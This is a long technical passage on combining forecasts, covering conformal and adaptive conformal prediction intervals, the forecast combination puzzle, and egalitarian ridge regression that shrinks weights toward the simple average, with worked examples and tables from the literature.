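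The closest test on combined forecasts is in *Stacked conformal prediction* (Marques, 2025), which combines a random forest and CatBoost by linear regression without a penalty. The combination is quick to refit, so Marques could use full conformal prediction on it without setting data aside. The base models learned from the earlier outcomes but not from the new one, so the new pair of forecasts and outcome is not quite like the earlier pairs. Marques proves that coverage is still approximately right if removing one observation barely changes the models. On California house prices, the 90 percent intervals covered 89.9 percent of outcomes with a median width of about $119,000. Conformalized quantile regression, a standard method that holds back calibration data, covered 90.8 percent with a median width of about $157,000. On a smaller data set from Ames, Iowa, the widths were about $59,000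 and $69,000. The comparison method used only a random forest, so part of the gain may come from the better base models. House sales in random order are also a much easier case than a time series.

### Why a time series breaks the guarantee

The order of a time series usually matters, because the newest pair can differ systematically from the older ones, for example after electricity demand grows, a well closes or a weather service revises one of its models. Forecast errors are also correlated over time, so a large error today makes a large one tomorrow more likely. In either case, the newest residual is no longer equally likely to have each rank.

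If the errors are normal and their spread doubles, an interval's coverage falls from 90 percent to 59 percent until the past errors used to set its width reflect the change. Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024) tested several quantile-regression methods on French electricity prices from 2020 and 2021 in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*. When prices surged after September 2021, none of these methods reached the target coverage, even though regular refitting on recent data had widened the intervals. Neither the Gaussian formula nor conformal ridge adjusts its intervals directly in response to misses.

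### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add such a mechanism. The forecaster keeps the target miss rate ε fixed but builds each interval with a working level $\varepsilon_t$, and adjusts it after every outcome:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\gamma(\varepsilon-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With ε = 0.1 and their choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits offset one miss, so the level is stable only when one outcome in ten falls outside.

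The level can leave the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is the whole real line, which cannot miss, so the level rises again. Above 1 the interval is empty and always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore never strays further than γ outside the range. Adding up the updates over T steps then gives

$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\varepsilon\Big|\le\frac{\max(\varepsilon_1,1-\varepsilon_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

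for any sequence of data whatever. Like the regret bounds, this follows from algebra alone.

The bound is loose for short records. With $\varepsilon_1=0.1$ and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, so the miss rate could be as high as 28 percent after 1,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, it is within 1.8 percentage points of the target. A step size of 0.05 reduces the bound to 19/T, but three misses in a row would push the level from 0.1 to below zero, making the next interval infinite.

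The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole stream. In *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) point out that the proof uses no property of conformal prediction, so even random sets would satisfy the bound, provided that the forecaster predicts everything at levels below 0 and nothing at levels above 1. They compared conformal least squares (conformal ridge with λ = 0) with the classical least-squares interval, adapting the level of both, by predicting the quality scores of 6,397 wines one at a time. The conformal intervals missed 9.94 percent of the scores and the classical intervals 9.91 percent. The finite intervals had average widths of 2.4005 and 2.4008, respectively. The conformal method produced five infinite intervals and the classical one 14. Once the level adapts, the choice between the two formulas seems to matter little, at least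 on these data, which are not a time series.

Average coverage can hide poor coverage in particular conditions. In one-step forecasts on wind data, *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) reports 90.5 percent coverage for adaptive conformal inference overall but only 76 percent in one of four regions of the predictors. A method designed to balance coverage across the regions kept all four between 89 and 91 percent, with slightly narrower intervals. Coverage also varies over time. For electricity demand in New South Wales, *conformalForecast* (2026) finds coverage close to 90 percent over the full evaluation period, but marked swings when it counts only the latest 100 intervals.

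Many users dislike infinite intervals, and some software prevents them by keeping the working level above 0. The level then can't fall far enough after a run of misses, so the bound no longer holds. Manokhin found two implementations that do this, and their miss rates reached 14 and 33 percent at a 10 percent target.

### Conformal ridge five hours ahead

The update depends on whether the last interval missed the actual value, but a forecast for five hours ahead cannot be checked for five hours. Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online*, keeps a separate working level for each horizon and updates it once that horizon's errors are known. The bound above then holds for each horizon separately.

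The demonstration uses conformal ridge on hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia. The predictors are calendar information and the last 24 hours of demand rather than the forecasts of other models, but the algebra is the same. The first 477 values serve as training data, and generalised cross-validation on past data sets the penalty. With γ = 0.005 throughout, Hallberg Szabadváry first set a 10 percent target for every horizon and then let the target rise with the horizon:

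| Hours ahead | Misses at a 10% target | Average width | Rising target | Misses | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 0.54 | 10% | 10.2% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 10.2% | 0.99 | 15% | 14.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 9.6% | 1.21 | 20% | 19.4% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 9.1% | 1.49 | 25% | 24.3% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 8.7% | 1.71 | 30% | 29.5% | 1.01 |

The miss rates stay close to their targets. Holding the target at 10 percent makes the interval for the fifth hour more than three times as wide as the one for the first, while accepting 30 percent misses cuts the fifth-hour width by about 40 percent. In a third run, larger step sizes for the later hours brought the miss rates slightly closer to the targets, but the working levels for hours 4 and 5 swung widely. Hallberg Szabadváry also kept every working level at or above 2/n, where n is the number of observations, because the formula is undefined below that, and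 acknowledges that this can break the bound. The example is meant as an illustration and does not compare the method with others, so it shows that the updates can hold a target but not that ridge gives narrow intervals.

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares interval methods but doesn't include conformal ridge. Adaptive conformal inference and ordinary parametric intervals both reached the 90 percent coverage target, while three conformal methods fell short. A multi-step conformal method had the best balance of coverage and width. Conformal methods therefore don't automatically give better coverage on time series.

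### What each interval assumes and promises

The reservoir problem covers 43 months with no new outcomes, so adaptive conformal inference cannot update its intervals. The Gaussian interval can still be computed because the base forecasts are known in advance. It uses the frozen weights and the leverage computed from the last known matrix A. Its coverage then depends on the weights staying right for the whole period.

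| Interval | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Base forecasts known in advance, a fixed penalty, and outcomes that stay within the scenario set | Contains the forecast that sequential ridge would have made; no probability for the outcome |
| Gaussian | Fixed weights drawn from a normal distribution that matches λ, and normal noise of constant, known variance | The stated coverage at every step, for the base forecasts at hand |
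| Conformal ridge | Exchangeable pairs, and a penalty fixed in advance | At least the stated coverage at every step, averaged over possible records and base forecasts |
| Adaptive conformal | Outcomes that keep arriving, and a working level free to pass 0 and 1 | A share of misses that approaches the target over a long stream; nothing for any single step |

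## When estimated weights should beat the simple average

The regret bounds limit how far regression can fall behind the simple average on any record, but they don't show which of the two is likely to be more accurate. According to Elliott and Liao, that depends on how much accuracy the best weights would gain if they were known and how much is lost by estimating them.

### The break-even condition

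Let $\mu_t$ be the best forecast that anyone could make of $y_t$ with the available information. The outcome differs from it by a shock with variance $\sigma_0^2$, which no forecaster can foresee. Each base forecast equals $\mu_t$ plus that forecaster's own noise, and V is the covariance matrix of the noise. If the weights sum to one, $\mu_t$ cancels out of the error and the expected squared error, or loss, is $\sigma_0^2+w'Vw$. The simple average and the Bates–Granger weights then have losses of

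$$L_{\text{avg}}=\sigma_0^2+\frac{\mathbf 1'V\mathbf 1}{N^2},\qquad L_{\text{opt}}=\sigma_0^2+\frac{1}{\mathbf 1'V^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

With two forecasts, estimating the weights means regressing $y_t-m_{2,t}$ on the difference $m_{1,t}-m_{2,t}$. Call the variance of that difference D. With T past observations, the estimated weight has a variance of about $L_{\text{opt}}/(TD)$. An error of δ in the weight adds $\delta^2D$ to the loss, so on average the estimation error adds $L_{\text{opt}}/T$, and D drops out. Each further free weight costs the same amount again. N forecasts have N − 1 free weights, so regression has the lower expected loss when

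$$\frac{L_{\text{avg}}-L_{\text{opt}}}{L_{\text{opt}}}>\frac{N-1}{T}.$$

Take two forecasters with independent noise of variances 0.5 and 1. The best weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and they reduce the noise variance from 0.375 to 0.333. How much this matters depends on the size of the unforeseeable shock:

| Variance of the shock | Loss of the average | Loss of the best weights | Relative gain | Observations needed |
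|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 12.5% | more than 8 |
| 1 | 1.375 | 1.333 | 3.1% | more than 32 |
| 4 | 4.375 | 4.333 | 0.96% | more than 104 |

The forecasters are the same in all three rows. The shock doesn't change the best weights, but it makes them harder to estimate, because past outcomes become a noisier guide to who was closer to $\mu_t$. For a variable like the one in the last row, it would take 26 years of quarterly data to justify estimating a single weight.

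The threshold (N − 1)/T slightly favors regression because it understates the loss from estimating the weights. If the errors are normal, the exact loss is (N − 1)/(T − N), which moves the break-even point in the middle row from 32 observations to 34. The difference is larger for short records with many forecasts. With ten forecasts and 30 observations, the approximate loss is 30 percent and the exact loss is 45 percent.

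For two forecasts, the gain equals $(w^{\text{opt}}-\tfrac12)^2D$, so regression breaks even with the simple average when the best weight is exactly one standard error from one half. In the example with a shock variance of 1 and 32 observations, the best weight is 0.67 and its standard error is 0.17, so regression roughly breaks even. When regression is only just justified, the data are therefore far too weak to prove that the weights are unequal.

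### When the gain is zero, and when it is large

With equal weights, the covariance between the average's noise and one forecaster's noise is that forecaster's row sum in V, divided by N. If one row sum is lower than the others, moving a little weight to that forecaster reduces the variance of the combined forecast. If all the row sums are equal, the simple average already has the lowest variance of any combination with weights that sum to one.

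Equal row sums don't require identical forecasters. Elliott and Liao give an example with four forecasters in two pairs, as if the two in each pair worked at the same bank. All variances are equal, forecasters in the same pair share one correlation, and forecasters in different pairs share another. Each row of the covariance matrix has one variance, one within-pair covariance and two cross-pair covariances, so the row sums are equal. The gain over the simple average also grows with the square of the distance between equal weights and the best weights, so it stays small when the covariance matrix is close to one with equal row sums.

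Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, call the same condition the Golden Criterion and describe it as missing from the literature, although Elliott and Liao had already credited it to a 2016 textbook. Their new contribution is to apply it to forecasts of the US equity premium (the return on shares above that on Treasury bills) from 13 predictors between 1996 and 2019. The condition nearly held for forecasts a month ahead and failed at longer horizons. At 12 and 24 months, optimised weights that corrected for bias or emphasised recent data did best. At one month, both the equal and the optimised weights did worse than forecasting the historical mean.

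Large gains need a forecaster or subgroup that is much better than the rest, or noise that is negatively correlated. If the two noise variances in the example were 0.2 and 1 instead of 0.5 and 1, with a shock variance of 1, the gain would rise from 3.1 to 11.4 percent, and nine observations would be enough for estimated weights to beat the simple average. If instead one forecaster's noise were always −3 times the other's, weights of 3/4 on the better forecaster and 1/4 on the other would remove the noise completely, while the simple average would be as noisy as the better forecaster alone. But if the two opposite noises were of equal size, the simple average would cancel them too, and regression would gain nothing.

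### The worst case for the simple average

Neither source of large gains is common in surveys. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the pairs Elliott and Liao examined had nearly equal noise variances and positive correlations. (They approximated $\mu_t$ with a forecast based only on last quarter's growth, so anything else the professionals all knew counts as shared noise and raises the estimated correlations.) Elliott and Liao therefore asked how badly the simple average can do when all variances are equal, no correlation is negative and the best weights are non-negative.

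Their worst case is a panel with two groups. The $N_1$ forecasters in the first group have uncorrelated noise. Those in the second are near copies of one another, and each has a correlation of $1/N_1$ with every member of the first group. The best combination averages the first group and ignores the second. The first group's average has $1/N_1$ of a single forecaster's noise variance, and its covariance with any copy is the same, so adding a copy cannot reduce the variance. The simple average does worse because it puts most of its weight on the copies.

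This suggests a method that needs no regression: compute the past error of every subset average with at least three members and use the best one. Elliott and Liao tested it in simulations with 100 past observations, a shock variance of 1 and noise variances of 1. These are some of the resulting losses:

| Panel | Best weights, if known | Regression | Simple average | Best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
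| 6 forecasts, 4 near copies | 1.500 | 1.578 | 1.687 | 1.525 |
| 6 forecasts, 1 to be dropped | 1.200 | 1.265 | 1.223 | 1.258 |
| 7 forecasts, random correlations, best weights non-negative | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 |
| 7 forecasts, random correlations, best weights of any sign | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 |

The simple average does much worse than estimated weights in the first panel, but a forecaster would notice that four of the six forecasts there are almost identical. In the third panel the simple average does better, which is typical when the weights are non-negative. With seven forecasts and 100 observations, the gain from weighting was smaller than the error added by estimating the weights in nearly all the random panels. With 200 observations, this was still true in 90 percent of them.

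The last row allows the best weights to be negative and changes nothing else, yet it reverses the ranking, with regression having a loss 5 percent lower than the simple average. The survey data motivated the restrictions on variances and correlations, but Elliott and Liao separately assumed that the best weights are not negative. Two highly correlated forecasters of slightly different quality are enough to produce a negative weight. Their argument that the possible gains are small therefore depends on an assumption that the survey evidence doesn't establish, and ridge regression can use the negative weights that this assumption excludes.

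They also prove that the two losses converge as the number of forecasts grows, if the largest eigenvalue of V stays bounded. The noise variance of the simple average is then at most that eigenvalue divided by N, so the best weights can barely improve on it, while the error from estimating them keeps growing. The theorem does not apply if all forecasters share some positive correlation, as they seem to in the survey, because the largest eigenvalue then grows in proportion to N.

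### A test on the Survey of Professional Forecasters

Elliott and Liao then compared the simple average with estimated weights on the survey's real GDP forecasts. They computed the loss of each method for every group of three forecasters who had forecast more than 40 of the same quarters, 6,648 triplets in all. On quarters left out of the estimation, the simple average had the lower loss in about half of the triplets.

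The count is less decisive than it looks because the triplets share forecasters and quarters, so they amount to far fewer than 6,648 separate tests. The theory also predicts a split near one half over a wide range. In the simulations with random correlations and non-negative best weights, the simple average had the lower expected loss in every design, yet it beat the estimated weights in only 50 to 54 percent of the draws. The survey result is consistent with small gains from weighting that estimation error offsets, but it can't show which method is slightly better.

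### Estimation error, explained three times

The break-even condition builds on an older account. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to the error in estimating the weights from a finite sample, and supports this with simulations and a second look at a study by Stock and Watson. The argument is clearest when the best weights are equal. Estimated weights then differ from the best ones only by noise, and their extra loss is roughly the average squared difference between the forecast they produce and the simple average. *Combining forecasts – forty years later* (Wallis, 2011) gives the more general version, in which equal weights are biased but the squared bias is often smaller than the variance of the estimated weights. For two forecasts, comparing the squared bias with that variance gives the one-standard-error rule above.

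Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, reach the same place by treating the weights as random variables from the start. The textbook proof that the best combination is at least as good as every base forecast holds for fixed weights. With random weights w and 1 − w that are independent of the two forecasts, the variance of the combination has an additional term,

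$$\text{var}(w)\,\text{var}(m_1-m_2),$$

which is the estimation cost $L_{\text{opt}}/T$ derived earlier. If the weights are correlated with the forecasts, the combination can also be biased even though each forecast is unbiased, and if their joint distribution is skewed, the best average weight itself moves.

These extra effects were minor in their simulation. They made two forecasts of a series, one from its last value and one from the value before that, estimated the weights from 30 observations and repeated this a million times. Where the two forecasts were equally accurate, the estimated weights gave an error variance 3 to 4 percent higher than the simple average did. Where one forecast was much better, the estimated weights were up to 16 percent more accurate. The squared bias was negligible throughout.

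In one setting, equal and estimated weights almost exactly break even, with error variances of 1.4637 and 1.4636. Without the terms due to estimation, the variance would be 1.411, so the variance with equal weights is 3.7 percent higher than with the best weights. The weights are estimated from 28 pairs of past errors, and the break-even formula predicts that estimating them raises the variance by 1/28, or 3.6 percent. The formula is meant for large samples, but it correctly predicts the near tie in this small one.

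The simulation also supports the advice, repeated by Smith and Wallis, to ignore the correlations between forecast errors and weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. Where the forecasts were equally good, this rule was at most about 1 percent worse than the simple average. Where the estimated optimal weights improved on the simple average by 16 percent, the rule improved on it by 14 percent. The rule falls further short of the best weights when the correlations are high and the variances differ. For the earlier pair with error variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.9, the rule gives an error variance of 1.38, compared with 2.15 for the simple average and 0.54 for the best weights.

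### Gains that weights summing to one cannot reach

All three accounts assume unbiased forecasts and weights that sum to one. *From Many Models, One* (2025) notes that Elliott and Liao assume unbiased forecasts, though their other conditions favour regression, such as a covariance matrix that never changes. Assuming unbiased forecasts favours the simple average, which cannot correct an error that all the forecasts share. If all forecasts in the earlier example were 0.3 too high, the bias would add 0.09 to the loss of the average, or 6.75 percent of the optimal loss. Adding a constant to the regression removes this bias. Estimating the constant raises the loss by 1/T of the optimal loss, which is less than the bias adds once there are at least 15 observations. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) also uses past errors, but it corrects the combined forecast for the persistence of its own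 errors, which requires fewer estimates than correcting every base forecast.

The sum of the weights matters most when forecasters know different things. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2019) simulates an outcome that is the sum of two independent signals and some noise. Each forecaster observes and forecasts a different one of the signals. If the signals and the noise all have a variance of 1, equal weights are the best weights that sum to one, with a loss of 1.5, so the break-even condition puts the gain from regression at zero. But giving each forecast a weight of 1 recovers both signals and lowers the loss to 1. A regression that leaves the sum of the weights free has two weights to estimate and breaks even with the simple average at about four observations.

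Wallis analyses the case where forecasters share some information, following a 1989 article by Granger. Each of N forecasters combines one public signal with a private one. If all signals are equally accurate, every forecaster gives the public signal half the weight, and so does the average of their forecasts. The best forecast would give all N + 1 signals equal weight. With ten forecasters and signals whose mean squared error is 1, the average has a mean squared error of 0.275 and the best forecast 0.091. Changing the weights on the ten forecasts cannot close this gap if the weights sum to one, because the forecasters are interchangeable. A forecaster who also has the forecast based on public information alone can close it by giving the average a weight of 1.82 and the public forecast a weight of −0.82.

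The public forecast is rarely observable, but earlier forecasts can be used in its place. Wallis cites work by Crowe that adjusted the average of the Consensus Economics growth forecasts for 38 countries according to the average's latest revision. For 2007 and 2008, years not used for estimation, the adjustment would have reduced the RMSE by about 5 percent.

Ridge regression does not constrain the sum of the weights, so it can produce solutions of this kind. This leaves one more weight to estimate. A penalty reduces the added estimation error but may also shrink the sum.

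### Matching the best model or improving on it

Qian and colleagues argue that part of the puzzle comes from using a method for the wrong purpose. Sometimes no combination can do much better than the best base forecast, so the sensible aim is to match that forecast without knowing in advance which one it is. They call this combining for adaptation. In other cases, such as the two separate signals, a combination can be much better than every base forecast, and they call aiming for that gain combining for improvement.

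In the worst case, and up to constants, the excess loss from trying to match the best of N forecasts over T observations is (ln N)/T. For the best convex combination, it is N ln(1 + T/N)/T when T exceeds N². With ten forecasts and 200 observations, these are about 0.01 and 0.15. Regression incurs the larger excess loss even when the best combination is no more accurate than the best single forecast.

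The simulations compare regression with AFTER, a form of exponential weighting that also uses each forecast's estimated error variance. When one of two forecasts came from the true model and the other was just the historical mean, AFTER did better than regression throughout, and regression did worse than the simple average when the signal was weak. With the two separate signals, AFTER did worse than the simple average, because it is designed to favor a single forecast and both were needed. Regression did best there when the signals were strong. Each method therefore did worse than the simple average in some setting, partly because of the choice of method.

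The simple average may be less robust than its reputation suggests. Adding a useless third forecast that is always zero to the two-signal example raises the simple average's loss from 1.5 to 1.89, whereas a regression only has one more weight to estimate. In practice, analysts usually discard poor forecasts before combining the rest, so published comparisons start from panels in which equal weights do well. This helps explain the simple average's success, alongside estimation error. In one simulation, Qian and colleagues ranked 20 models and combined only the best. With the top 10 percent, AFTER was 0.2 percent better than the simple average and regression was 1.7 percent worse. With the top 80 percent, AFTER was 5.5 percent better and regression was 15 percent worse. Screening helps the simple average, but it also removes most of regression's estimation error.

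One proposal is to run AFTER a second time, on three combined forecasts: the simple average, regression and AFTER itself. Choosing among only three candidates adds little forecast error. On Survey of Professional Forecasters data for inflation, output growth and unemployment, this two-level method was never more than 3 percent worse than the simple average and was up to 10 percent better.

Regression alone did far worse on the same survey. From 1968 to 1990, with 13 or 14 forecasters, its mean squared error was 1.6 to 2.2 times that of the simple average. From 2000 to 2013, with 19 forecasters, the ratio for inflation was 5.7 or 8.1, depending on how the missing forecasts were filled in. Estimation error easily explains these results, since the first weights came from only 20 quarters. But for unemployment in the later period, regression was only 1 to 3 percent worse than the simple average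 despite the same short sample, so the possible gain from unequal weights must have been large.

### When the best weights do not stay put

The break-even condition assumes that the best weights are constant. If they change, a regression on the whole record estimates something like their average over time. That average may still be closer to today's best weights than 1/N is, so a change alone doesn't favour equal weights. Estimated weights can do much worse than the simple average when the change reverses the ranking of the forecasts. If the best weight on the first of two forecasts drops to 0.2 after years at 0.8, the old weight has four times the excess loss of the simple average, because excess loss is proportional to the squared distance from the best weight.

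Qian and colleagues simulated a series whose dynamics change at steps 50 and 100, and combined six autoregressive forecasts (forecasts from the series' own past values). This table shows the error relative to the simple average:

| Data used for the weights | Regression | Inverse-error weights | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 1.03 | 1.005 | 1.05 |
| Last 40 steps | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
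| Last 20 steps | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With the whole record, the simple average beat all three methods. Shorter windows helped the methods that estimate few parameters. They hurt regression because six weights estimated from 20 observations are very imprecise. With a short window, two simple rules beat the simple average, so instability is no reason to give up on unequal weights.

### Why accuracy tests seldom settle the matter

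Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) offer a competing explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They argue that the usual statistical tests can rarely distinguish two sets of weights applied to the same forecasts, which favors the simple average because it is the benchmark the tests must reject. They object that Smith and Wallis assume equal weights are optimal and ignore the estimation of the models that produce the forecasts.

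In one simulation, the best weight on the first of two forecasts is 0.25, so equal weights are wrong. The forecaster uses the first half of the sample to estimate the weight and the second half to test whether it beats equal weights. For every sample size below 1,000, the test detects the difference less than half the time. A theorem generalises this to other weights and measures of accuracy. If two sets of weights differ by less than the order of $T^{-1/4}$, the chance that the test detects the difference falls to zero as the sample size $T$ grows. Estimated weights normally come within the order of $T^{-1/2}$ of the best ones. For 10,000 observations, $T^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $T^{-1/2}$ is 0.01.

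A test can easily miss the advantage of better weights, because the loss is nearly flat around the best weights and the squared errors being compared are very noisy. In the two-forecaster example with a shock variance of 1, regression starts to beat the simple average after 32 observations. But even if the forecaster knew the best weights exactly, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would need about 350 evaluation steps to have an even chance of detecting their advantage over the average. So finding no significant difference over 40 or 100 quarters is almost no evidence that the weights don't matter.

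Low power can explain why studies fail to find an advantage for estimated weights, but not why those weights sometimes do much worse than the simple average. Regression did much worse on the survey data with 13 to 19 forecasters, and estimation error is the better explanation there. The two explanations also lead to different remedies. Frazier and colleagues trace the problem to estimating the models first and the weights afterwards, and recommend estimating both in one step. In an example with daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, this removed the forecast combination puzzle. But one-step estimation requires control over the models, and a forecaster who combines survey answers, purchased forecasts or finished simulations can estimate only the weights.

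## Shrinking the weights toward the simple average

When the base forecasts differ in quality but the record is too short to estimate good weights, regression and the simple average are both poor choices. Weights somewhere between the two can do better. Ordinary ridge doesn't produce them, because it shrinks the weights toward zero. Egalitarian ridge pulls them toward 1/N instead:

$$\min_w\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-w'm_t)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w_i-\frac1N\Big)^2 .$$

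Diebold and Shin (2017), in *Beating the Simple Average*, gave the method this name and noted that ordinary ridge software can compute it. If each weight is 1/N plus a deviation $d_i$, the combined forecast is the simple average $\bar m_t$ plus $d'm_t$, and the problem becomes

$$\min_d\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big((y_t-\bar m_t)-d'm_t\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i^2 .$$

This is ordinary ridge with the errors of the simple average as the outcomes. If the base forecasts don't help predict those errors, the deviations stay near zero. The matrix A and the step-by-step updates are the same as before, and the forecaster only adds λ/N to each entry of b at the start. Before any outcome is known, each weight is 1/N.

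In the two-model example, egalitarian ridge with λ = 1 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 at step 3, where ordinary ridge gave 0.7 and 0.2. The forecasts for (2, 1) drift apart as the penalty grows:

| Penalty λ | Ridge | Egalitarian ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

Over the three steps with λ = 1, egalitarian ridge had a total squared error of 1.01. Ordinary ridge had 4.27, mostly because its first forecast was zero, and the simple average had 0.75.

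The worst-case guarantee also improves. The ridge identity holds for any outcomes, so it holds when the errors of the simple average take their place. Comparing with d = 0 and using the limit on the leverage gives

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{egalitarian}}\le\sqrt{1+\frac{NX^2}{\lambda}}\;\text{RMSE}_{\text{average}},$$

where X is again the largest absolute base forecast. With ten forecasts, X = 1 and λ = 100, egalitarian ridge can be at most 5 percent worse than the simple average on any record. The forecaster doesn't need to know the average's error in advance, as the similar bound for ordinary ridge required.

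When the weights shrink toward the simple average, scenario intervals no longer collapse onto zero. The invented outcomes have the same coefficients in the forecast as before, so the interval shifts but keeps its width. For step 5 of the example with λ = 100, it moves from 0.18–0.33 to 1.48–1.64, close to the simple average of 1.5.

1/N is a better target than zero when the best weights lie closer to it, which happens whenever they sum to more than one half. The weights on reasonable forecasts of the same quantity nearly always meet this condition. The weights on forecasts that explain almost nothing, such as forecasts of monthly stock returns, may not.

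### The Bayesian version of 1990

Diebold and Pauly had proposed shrinking toward equal weights in 1990, in a Bayesian form. Their weights are

$$\frac1N+\kappa\Big(\hat w_i^{\text{LS}}-\frac1N\Big),$$

where $\hat w^{\text{LS}}$ is the least-squares estimate and κ is a number between 0 and 1. The prior belief is that the weights are equal, and κ is smaller when that belief is stronger. They estimated the strength of the belief from the data.

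Here every combination of weights shrinks by the same proportion, whereas egalitarian ridge shrinks most the combinations that the data determine least precisely. For the earlier pair of base forecasts with a correlation of 0.95, a penalty of 0.1 keeps 95 percent of the estimated deviation in the sum of the weights but only a third of the deviation in their difference. Diebold and Shin call the two methods closely related and consider ridge simpler to implement.

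### The best penalty for two forecasts

Suppose the weights are ½ + δ and ½ − δ, so that they sum to one. The error of the simple average is then

$$y_t-\bar m_t=\delta x_t+e_t,\qquad x_t=m_{1,t}-m_{2,t},$$

where $e_t$ is noise with variance $s^2$. Let S be the sum of the $x_t^2$ over the record. Least squares estimates δ with a variance of $s^2/S$, and ridge with the penalty $\lambda\delta^2$ multiplies that estimate by S/(S + λ). The expected squared error of the ridge estimate is

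$$\frac{\lambda^2\delta^2+s^2S}{(S+\lambda)^2}.$$

The first term in the numerator comes from bias and the second from estimation error. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

$$\lambda^*=\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The best penalty doesn't depend on the length of the record. It has the same form as Koehler's λ = σ²/a, with the squared deviation in place of the prior variance. At this penalty the expected squared error is

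$$\frac{1}{S/s^2+1/\delta^2}.$$

Regression has an error of $s^2/S$ and the simple average has an error of $\delta^2$. At the best penalty, the reciprocal of ridge's error is the sum of the reciprocals of these two errors, so ridge has a smaller error than either method whenever $\delta$ is not zero. If $\delta$ is zero, the best penalty is infinite and ridge is the simple average.

The forecasters with noise variances of 0.5 and 1 and a shock variance of 1, which broke even at 32 observations, make this concrete. Their best weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so δ = 1/6. The noise variance is 4/3, and the best penalty is 4/3 × 36 = 48. These are the excess losses over the best weights:

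| Past observations | Regression | Simple average | Ridge, λ = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.033 |
| 32 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.008 |

With 32 observations, ridge halves the estimated deviation and has half the excess loss of either alternative. But total loss falls only 1.5 percent, from 1.375 to 1.354, because most of it comes from the unforeseeable shock.

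(The penalty of 48 counts the deviation once. The egalitarian formula sums over both weights and counts it twice, so there the best λ is 24.)

When the weights must sum to one, the sum of their squared deviations from 1/N equals the sum of their squares minus the constant 1/N. Shrinking toward zero is therefore the same as shrinking toward equal weights, and both are equivalent to adding λ/T to every model's error variance in the Bates–Granger formula. In the example, λ/T = 24/32 = 0.75, which raises the error variances from 1.5 and 2 to 2.25 and 2.75, while the covariance stays at 1. The formula then gives the better forecaster a weight of 0.583, exactly halfway between 1/2 and 2/3.

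### The forecaster doesn't know the deviation

The penalty doesn't have to be exact. It follows from the error formula that any λ between half and twice the best value, here 24 to 96, beats both regression and the simple average, whatever the length of the record. A penalty that is too large still beats the simple average, but by less. At 32 observations, penalties of 4.8 and 480 both give an excess loss of 0.035.

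However, λ* depends on δ, and a forecaster who knew δ would not need a regression. The natural substitute is to put the least-squares estimate of δ into the formula. With normal noise of known variance, a numerical calculation gives these excess losses, measured in units of regression's own:

| True deviation, in standard errors | Regression | Simple average | Ridge, best penalty | Ridge, estimated penalty |
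|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.18 |

At the break-even point, estimating the penalty removes more than half of ridge's advantage. When the deviation is two standard errors, ridge with an estimated penalty is worse than plain regression. It never does very badly, but the proof that ridge beats the average no longer applies to it. These results are for the easy case of one free weight and a relationship that never changes.

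### Euro-area growth with 25 forecasters

Diebold and Shin tried the method on the European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, using forecasts of real GDP growth in the euro area one year ahead. Because forecasters join, leave and skip quarters, Diebold and Shin kept the 25 most frequent respondents and filled the gaps with a linear filter. They estimated the weights on the last 20 quarters, moved the window forward one quarter at a time, and evaluated the forecasts from the third quarter of 2000 to the first quarter of 2014. With 25 weights and 20 observations, least squares has no unique solution, so every regression needed a penalty.

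They first picked, from a grid of 200 values, the constant penalty that turned out best over the whole evaluation period. Then they repeated the exercise in real time, choosing the penalty anew in each window by cross-validation: leave out one quarter, fit the weights to the rest, forecast the missing quarter, and keep the penalty with the smallest errors. In a second version they also left out the quarters on either side of the one being forecast. Besides ridge and the lasso, they tested an egalitarian lasso, which penalises the absolute deviations from 1/N, and two-step methods that use the lasso to discard forecasters before combining the rest. These are the RMSEs, in percentage points of growth:

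| Method | Best penalty in hindsight | Real time, one quarter left out | Real time, three quarters left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.629 | 1.518 | 1.635 |
| Lasso | 1.596 | 2.090 | 2.074 |
| Egalitarian ridge | 1.612 | 1.801 | 1.763 |
| Egalitarian lasso | 1.612 | 2.075 | 1.856 |
| Lasso selection, then simple average | 1.482 | 1.562 | 1.599 |
| Lasso selection, then egalitarian ridge | 1.482 | 2.065 | 2.115 |
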